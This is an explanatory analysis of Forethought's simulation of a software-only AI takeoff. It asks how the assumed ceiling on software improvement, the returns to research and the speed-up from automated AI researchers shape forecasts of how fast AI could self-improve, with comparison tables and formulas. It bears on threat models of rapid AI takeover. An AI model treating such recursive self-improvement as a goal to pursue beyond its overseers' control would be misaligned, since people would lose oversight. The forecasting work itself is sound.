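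Davidson's older model caps improvement at the level of the human brain, so it can be compared with Forethought's August study only on the distance to human learning. Measured from the start of 2026, that distance is 9.6 orders of magnitude in the older model and about 5 to 9 in the August study. The older figure is higher because the older model assumes that training AGI takes far more computation than the August study's assumptions imply for ASARA.

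Forethought's calculation of r contains a small mismatch in starting dates. To allow for returns worsening before ASARA arrives, it assumes that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its limit and lowers r from 1.7 to 1.2 over the next three orders of magnitude. But its gradual variant, which starts from roughly the same point, has a midpoint of 14 orders of magnitude. With 14 instead of ten, the same rule would lower r only to about 1.3.

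### What does an order of magnitude buy?

Past AI systems best illustrate what gains in effective compute mean in practice. Forethought notes that it took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and three more to reach o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. At tenfold growth a year, each step corresponds to about three orders of magnitude of effective compute, from chips and software together.

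For AI beyond the human level, Forethought uses an estimate by Greenblatt. He thinks a million-fold increase in effective compute, or six orders of magnitude, might allow 1,000 times as many copies, each of which thinks four times as fast and is significantly more capable. The table shows what this would mean for a company that starts with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of a top human expert. The last column shows the gain per order of magnitude if it is spread evenly over all six.

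| | Before | After a million-fold gain | Average effect of one OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | 30,000 | 30 million | 3.2 times as many |
| Thinking speed compared with a human | 30 times | 120 times | 1.26 times as fast |
| Capability above a top expert, in gaps between median and top expert | 0 | 2.7 | 0.44 of a gap |

The starting point is slightly better than ASARA, whose copies match the average researcher at the company. The capability figure comes from Greenblatt's guess that six orders of magnitude of effective compute equal eight orders of magnitude of rank within a profession. Forethought assumes that the median technical employee of a leading AI company ranks 1,000th in the world, so moving from median to top is three orders of magnitude of rank. Six orders of magnitude of effective compute therefore equal about 2.7 such moves (8 ÷ 3).

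Nobody can rank above first, so the extra eight orders of magnitude must mean something like being the best person in a profession 100 million times larger. Dividing by three also assumes that each tenfold improvement in rank brings the same increase in ability. If the logarithm of ability follows a bell curve, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume within a company, the increases get smaller toward the top. With 100,000 AI researchers worldwide, eight orders of magnitude of rank would then equal only about 1.6 gaps.

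Forethought's simulation counts six orders of magnitude of training efficiency as 12 orders of magnitude of equivalent copies. Greenblatt's estimate fits this unit if its gains in copies, speed and capability add up to 12. A thousand times as many copies provides three. Thinking four times as fast provides about one more, since the simulation assumes that extra speed helps research more than a proportional increase in copies. Greater capability would have to provide the other eight, or about three for each of the 2.7 gaps between median and top researchers. One top researcher would then be worth about 1,000 median researchers working in parallel.

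That is less extreme than it sounds, because the simulation also assumes that 1,000 times as many researchers would speed up research only eightfold. Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey gave a similar figure, 6.25, for the speed-up from replacing median researchers with top ones. The two estimates are therefore fairly consistent, although both are rough guesses.

How well the estimates fit together depends on how many gaps the gain in capability covers and which skills count. If it covers 1.6 gaps instead of 2.7, each gap would have to speed up research about 30-fold, far more than the survey's estimate. If only research taste matters once AI does all the coding, the survey's figure drops to 3.25. With Greenblatt's 2.7 gaps, a doubling of training efficiency would then be equivalent to about 1.4 doublings of copies, instead of the 2 that Forethought assumes.

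## How much does the assumed headroom change conclusions about a software-only takeoff?

The software ceiling limits how much AI could improve in a takeoff. It also affects how fast AI would improve along the way, because research becomes less productive as software nears its limit. Forethought's simulation can be used to compare this effect with other uncertainties, such as how productive automated research would be initially.

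### How the simulation works

The simulation starts when a company deploys ASARA on a fixed stock of chips, and it follows software one doubling at a time. It needs four inputs:

- the initial speed-up, which is how much faster software research goes once ASARA takes over
- r, the returns to software research at that moment
- N, the number of doublings between ASARA and the ceiling
- p, which measures how much it helps to have more researchers working in parallel

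Forethought's median for p is 0.3, so twice as many AI researchers would work 2^0.3 times as fast, a gain of 23%.

Each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. After each doubling, r falls by 1/N of its starting value, so it reaches zero at the ceiling. In the table's example, r starts at 2 and the ceiling is 40 doublings away.

| Doublings completed | r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before |
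|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10% shorter |
| 10 | 1.5 | 7% shorter |
| 20 | 1 | the same |
| 30 | 0.5 | 23% longer |
| 38 | 0.1 | 6.5 times as long |
| 40 | 0 | no further doublings |

Progress is fastest halfway to the ceiling in this example. After that, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

### How long would progress accelerate?

Because r falls in a straight line, we can calculate how long the acceleration lasts. When software has covered a share x of the distance to the ceiling, measured in orders of magnitude, r has fallen to (1 − x) times its starting value. It reaches 1 when

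x = 1 − 1/r

where r is the starting value. Progress accelerates until that point and slows afterwards. The table shows how many orders of magnitude software gains while progress is still accelerating.

| r at the start | Share of the distance | Headroom of 4 OOMs | Headroom of 11 OOMs | Headroom of 16 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 17% | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 1.7 | 41% | 1.6 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
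| 2 | 50% | 2.0 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 3.6 | 72% | 2.9 | 7.9 | 11.6 |

Forethought's median estimate of r is 1.2. At that value, progress accelerates for only a sixth of the way to the ceiling, so even with 16 orders of magnitude of headroom, it accelerates for less than three. If r is 1 or less, progress never accelerates, however high the ceiling is.

### How fast would progress become?

While r is above 1, each doubling of software increases the pace of research by p(1 − 1/r) doublings. Adding up these increases until r reaches 1 gives the highest pace, compared with the pace just after ASARA arrives:

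peak pace ÷ initial pace = 2^(pN[1 − 1/r − (ln r)/r])

The logarithm appears because r falls steadily during the acceleration, so each doubling adds less speed than the one before. The table compares a ceiling of 4 orders of magnitude (about 13.3 doublings) with one of 12 (about 40 doublings), both with p set to 0.3.

| r at the start | Peak speed-up, 4 OOMs | Peak speed-up, 12 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
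| 1.2 | 1.04 times | 1.13 times |
| 2 | 1.5 times | 3.6 times |
| 3.6 | 2.8 times | 21 times |

The ceiling hardly affects the top speed when r is 1.2, because progress barely accelerates under either ceiling, but when r is 3.6, the higher ceiling makes the top speed more than seven times as fast.

These figures count each doubling of training efficiency as one doubling of software. Forethought measures software in equivalent copies, so it counts each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software. Using its measure squares every speed-up in the table, raising the smallest to 1.08 and the largest to more than 400. The change of unit therefore matters very little when r is near 1 and a great deal when r is high.

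### How much progress would fit into one year?

The peak rate of progress may last only a few weeks, so Forethought reports how many years of AI progress, at the recent pace, fit into one year. It attributes only half of recent progress to software, so ten years of AI progress from software alone requires 20 years' worth of software progress.

The next table applies Forethought's formulas to the first year after ASARA, using the median initial speed-up of 8 and the median p of 0.3. It treats each order of magnitude of headroom as one year of AI progress and each year of progress as eight doublings of software, the reading of Forethought's units that fits its published results.

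| r at the start | Years of progress, 4 OOMs | Years of progress, 11 OOMs | Years of progress, 16 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 1.2 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 9.4 | 13.4 |
| 3.6 | 4.0 | 10.9 | 15.7 |

In the bottom row, software nearly reaches the ceiling within the year, so progress almost equals the headroom. In the top row, progress slows from the start and the ceiling makes little difference.

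In the row for 1.2, raising the headroom from 4 to 16 orders of magnitude nearly doubles the first year's progress, an effect that the peak speed doesn't show. Progress hardly accelerates in either case. Most of the difference comes from the slowdown, which is much sharper when the ceiling is close.

When r is 1.2, the initial speed-up affects the first year's progress more than the headroom does. With 11 orders of magnitude of headroom, raising the initial speed-up from 2 to 32, the range Forethought allows, increases that progress from 1.1 to 6.5 years. Raising the headroom from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, also Forethought's range, increases it only from 3.3 to 5.1 years. The value of r has the largest effect. Raising it across its range, from 0.4 to 3.6, increases the first year's progress from 0.9 to 10.9 years.

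The range for the initial speed-up is wide because different methods give very different answers. Surveys of AI researchers imply that ASARA would make software research 10, 21 or 28 times faster, depending on the question, and the simulation's formula gives 15. Forethought chose a median of 8 partly because weaker AI systems would have found many of the easy improvements before ASARA arrived.

### Forethought's probabilities

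Forethought ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from its ranges. The table gives the share of runs in which software alone compresses at least three years, or at least ten, of AI progress into a short period. In the gradual variant, AI speeds up research little by little over five years.

| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months | Gradual variant, one year | Gradual variant, four months |
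|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% | 59% | 48% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% | 32% | 24% |

The 18% chance of at least ten years of progress depends heavily on the assumed headroom. A run with less than ten orders of magnitude of headroom can't produce ten years of progress in any amount of time, and 40% of the main runs fall below that level. About three in ten of the remaining runs reach ten years, which gives the 18%. If the headroom were four orders of magnitude in every run, the chance would be zero.

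Every run has at least six orders of magnitude of headroom, so the ceiling never rules out three years of progress. But a ceiling of 4 would reduce the chance of making that much progress within a year. With the median values for the other inputs, it cuts the first year's progress from 4.3 years to 2.7.

Forethought concludes that progress could easily be more than three times as fast as in recent years, but could not be 30 times as fast for a whole year without a major change of paradigm. That upper limit follows from the assumed range of headroom, because 30 years of progress would take 30 orders of magnitude of improvement and no run allows more than 16.

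In the gradual variant, which assumes 9 to 19 orders of magnitude of headroom, the chance of ten years' progress nearly doubles. This doesn't test the headroom alone, because the median r also rises from 1.2 to 1.7 in that variant, with a range from about 0.57 to 5.1. Forethought attributes the more dramatic results to both changes, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

Training time matters much less than the ceiling. If software improved very quickly, training runs that last for months would delay the next generation of AI. In another variant, a company spends some of its software gains on shortening training runs. This changes the probabilities by no more than about two percentage points, partly because the company can let training runs get longer again once progress slows.

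### A low ceiling also lowers r

Forethought's estimate of r, treated so far as a separate input, also depends on the headroom. Forethought lowers r from 1.7 today to 1.2 at ASARA by assuming that software will use up three of its ten remaining orders of magnitude by then.

If software had only four orders of magnitude left at the earlier date, the default in Epoch AI's GATE, the same three orders of magnitude would use up three-quarters of the headroom. This would reduce r to about 0.4, and progress would slow from the moment ASARA arrived. The table repeats the calculation for other ceilings. Its probabilities that r is above 1 are based on a distribution with the same shape as Forethought's, which runs from a third of the median to three times the median.

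| Headroom before those 3 OOMs | r when ASARA arrives | Chance that r is above 1 | OOMs of accelerating progress after ASARA, at that r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 11% | 0 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 43% | 0 |
| 8 | 1.06 | 53% | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 58% | 1.1 |
| 14 | 1.3 | 63% | 2.8 |
| 19 | 1.4 | 66% | 4.8 |

If the headroom is below the break-even point of about 7.3 orders of magnitude, software has already passed its fastest stage by the time ASARA arrives, at least for the central estimate of r.

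A forecaster who accepts a low ceiling therefore can't leave r at 1.2 in the simulation. A ceiling four orders of magnitude above ASARA is seven above the level before the earlier progress, and for seven the straight-line rule gives an r of 0.97. The first two tables in this section that compare ceilings hold r fixed, so they understate how much the ceiling matters if r declines steadily.

Headroom beyond ten orders of magnitude makes less difference to whether progress accelerates. Raising the assumed headroom from 4 to 10 orders of magnitude increases the chance of acceleration by 47 percentage points, and raising it from 10 to 19 adds another eight.

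### How certain are the estimates of r?

Estimates of r depend partly on how fast software efficiency has grown, and that rate varies greatly between fields. Eth and Davidson cite doubling times of 16 months for image recognition, four to six months for training translation systems, four months for the board game Go and 25 days for the video game *Dota*.

For language models, Eth and Davidson start from the eight-month halving time for training computation and a halving time of about 3.6 months for the cost of running a model of given performance. The running-cost estimate also includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, while the training estimate leaves out improvements made after the main training run. They settle on six months for both kinds of efficiency. With the same growth in research effort, using 3.6 months instead of eight would more than double r.

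Forethought gives most weight to computer vision, where Epoch AI's data suggest that training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers (r = 1.4). But the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running AI, and a fourfold gain in training efficiency may only halve that cost. If Forethought counts only reductions in running costs, r could fall to about 1. It then raises the estimate to between 1 and 2 to account for methods such as removing unneeded parts of a trained network or passing easy tasks to smaller models. Even without counting gains in AI's capabilities, Forethought thinks r is fairly likely to exceed 1.

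Kokotajlo and Lifland use higher values of r. In their main case, it takes five years of human research to get AI from matching a company's median researcher to matching its best one, which increases total research by half, or about 0.6 doublings. They estimate that this step makes research about five times as fast, or 2.3 doublings, and dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives an r of about 4. If the step took ten years, r would be 2.3.

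This measurement differs from Forethought's. It relies on guesses about years of research and on a survey of eight people, and it counts gains in the value of research labour, while the other estimates start from savings in computation. Kokotajlo and Lifland say their value of 4 is at the high end of Davidson's calculations, and explain that they give more weight to jumps in the quality of AI.

With r at 4, progress would accelerate for three-quarters of the distance to the ceiling, which is 3 orders of magnitude if the headroom is 4 orders and 12 if it is 16. The ceiling's location should therefore matter most to people who expect the fastest takeoffs, even though the *AI 2027* supplement doesn't set a ceiling. By Forethought's rough calculation, its own model gives about a 20% chance of a takeoff faster than the supplement's median.

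### Would the acceleration stop after a few orders of magnitude?

In his full 2023 report, quoted in software engineer snewman's *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, Davidson gave about a 65% chance to a "software-only singularity", his term for a software-only takeoff. His median guess was that it would last for two to three orders of magnitude if it happened.

The straight-line rule gives a similar answer from his other inputs. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of the report, each doubling of cumulative spending on software research has produced about 1.25 doublings of software. With r at 1.25, progress accelerates for a fifth of his 12 orders of magnitude, or 2.4. The match may be a coincidence, because Kokotajlo and Lifland give his best guess for r under full automation as 2, and with that value progress would accelerate for six orders of magnitude.

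Davidson nevertheless expected superintelligence within a year of AGI unless people deliberately slowed down. He thought AGI would increase the research labour spent on software more than tenfold, so the first doubling of software would take a month or less, compared with about a year at the time. A year is long enough for several such doublings even if progress doesn't accelerate. He also thought AI would already be helping to design and make chips, so computing power might be growing quickly. His conclusion therefore doesn't depend on a very high software ceiling.

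snewman was more cautious. He expected research to become harder around the human level, where text written by people becomes less useful for training and no existing mind shows that further gains are possible. An OpenAI employee who took part in the discussion thought software would still have at least several orders of magnitude to gain once AI matched the company's staff. Newman's argument is a reason to expect r to fall before software reaches any ceiling, but he didn't estimate by how much.

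Forethought describes Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, as sceptical that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress.

That view is compatible with a high ceiling. With 11 orders of magnitude of headroom, acceleration lasts for exactly one order of magnitude if r starts at 1.1, which is well within Forethought's range. It also lasts for one if r starts at 1.2 and the headroom is 6 orders of magnitude. Someone could therefore agree with Forethought about the limits of software and with Erdil and Barnett about the length of the acceleration, because a small difference in r is enough to explain the shorter acceleration.

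### What if returns don't fall in a straight line?

The straight-line fall in r is a convenient assumption that no measurements support. Forethought says it "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might stay near their present level until software is within an order of magnitude of its limit, or get much worse long before then.

GATE instead multiplies the growth rate by the share of the headroom that remains. The table compares the peak speed-up under the straight-line rule, under constant returns until the last order of magnitude, and under GATE's rule applied to a fully automated workforce. As before, p is 0.3 and each doubling of training efficiency counts once.

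| r at the start | Headroom (OOMs) | Straight-line fall | Constant until the last OOM | GATE's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4 | 1.04 | 1.4 | 1 (no acceleration) |
| 1.2 | 12 | 1.13 | 3.5 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 12 | 3.6 | 45 | 5.7 |
| 3.6 | 4 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 3.6 | 12 | 21 | 240 | 25 |

If returns stay constant until software reaches its ceiling, headroom matters even when r is 1.2. Progress accelerates gently for 11 orders of magnitude instead of two, and the small gains in speed add up to a factor of 3.5. The finding that headroom has little effect on top speed when r is near 1 therefore depends on returns falling early.

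GATE's rule makes a low ceiling more restrictive than the straight-line rule does. With four orders of magnitude of headroom and r at 1.2, the limit slows progress from the first doubling more than the growing workforce speeds it up, so progress never accelerates, even though r is above 1. But with 12 orders of magnitude of headroom and r at 2 or more, GATE's rule allows a higher peak than the straight-line rule, because the workforce has time to grow very large before the limit has much effect.

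Returns could also fall faster than the straight line, for example if later improvements required experiments too large for the company's chips. If r fell twice as fast, it would reach zero halfway to the ceiling, which would have the same effect as halving the headroom. At r = 1.2 and 11 orders of magnitude of headroom, the acceleration would end after 0.9 orders of magnitude instead of 1.8.

Past data could in principle show which rule is better. If software has gained four orders of magnitude since 2014 and has four left, the straight-line rule implies that r has halved over that period, or fallen by a quarter if 12 are left. But researchers usually estimate r as an average over many years, and Forethought's range for r spans a factor of nine, so current data can't show whether r has halved, fallen by a quarter or stayed the same.

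Evidence from computing in general suggests that algorithms improve at very different rates in different fields. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of many families of algorithms over several decades. On large problems, close to half had hardly become more efficient, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. AI research uses many methods, and some could stop improving early while others continue.

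### Recent work on the condition for acceleration

Two papers from September 2026 are mainly about whether AI research would accelerate, which can be answered without assuming a ceiling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, gives a condition for self-sustaining acceleration at a given level of AI. The formula has no term for a ceiling. It requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1: the returns to research, the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI, and the effect of better technology on capabilities.

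The economists measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. By their rough estimate, acceleration would sustain itself if one more point on the index raised research effort by more than 15%. For example, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its researchers that much more productive. The economists' rough calculation from the last two years of progress suggests the real effect is smaller.

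A software ceiling would raise this threshold over time. The three quantities multiply, so if software progress used up enough of the headroom to halve the returns to research, each point on the index would have to raise research effort by 30% instead of 15%. Present measurements can show whether the condition holds now, but it might not last. Two of the economists work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. In their research note, METR (2026), they say they want to know whether to expect capabilities to grow faster than over the past five years.

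Chan and colleagues also focus on whether the feedback loop could overcome obstacles such as diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. According to the journalist 董 in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, they calculated that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation if returns stay near the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9.

Keeping returns at that level may require a lot of headroom. With Forethought's p of 0.3, a tenfold acceleration from the feedback loop alone takes 23 doublings of software (about seven orders of magnitude) if r stays at 1.9, and 66 doublings (20 orders of magnitude) if r stays at 1.2. Software is measured here in equivalent copies, so the corresponding gains in training efficiency would be about half as many orders of magnitude. The requirement would be much smaller if ASARA's arrival provided most of the speed-up, or if researchers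 working in parallel duplicated less of one another's work.

### What would be left if software reached a low ceiling?

If software has little room left to improve, a software-only takeoff would end early, but AI could still improve through better chips and more of them. Forethought's March 2025 note estimates how much improvement each could provide.

Chip designers could probably make current kinds of chips about 200 times more energy-efficient, a gain of roughly two orders of magnitude. New kinds of chips could approach the physical limit on ordinary computing, which would bring the total gain from chip technology to about six orders of magnitude. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go further.

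The estimate for chip production starts from electricity. AI chips use perhaps 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's supply, and that share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the economy's total energy supply by about 3,000 times. Together these give a factor of 300,000, which Forethought counts as about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's energy from space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

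The table combines these estimates with Forethought's figure of 12 orders of magnitude for software and with a ceiling of 4.

| Sources of improvement | Total with 12 OOMs of software | Total with 4 OOMs of software |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 12 | 4 |
| Software and chip technology | 18 | 10 |
| Software, chip technology and chip production on Earth | 23 | 15 |
| All of these, with all the sun's energy | 32 | 24 |

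With the lower ceiling, chips provide 11 of the 15 orders of magnitude available on Earth, or nearly three-quarters instead of about half.

The lower ceiling would affect timing much more, because hardware improves more slowly. If training runs kept growing about fivefold a year, hardware would take more than 11 years to supply the eight orders of magnitude that the lower ceiling removes.

AI could shorten that wait by improving chip design and automating factories. Open Philanthropy's report estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has yielded about five doublings in computation per dollar, compared with 1.25 doublings of efficiency for software. Davidson expected AI to automate much of this research years before AGI, although he acknowledged that physical experiments might slow it down and that making the latest chips sometimes requires building new factories.
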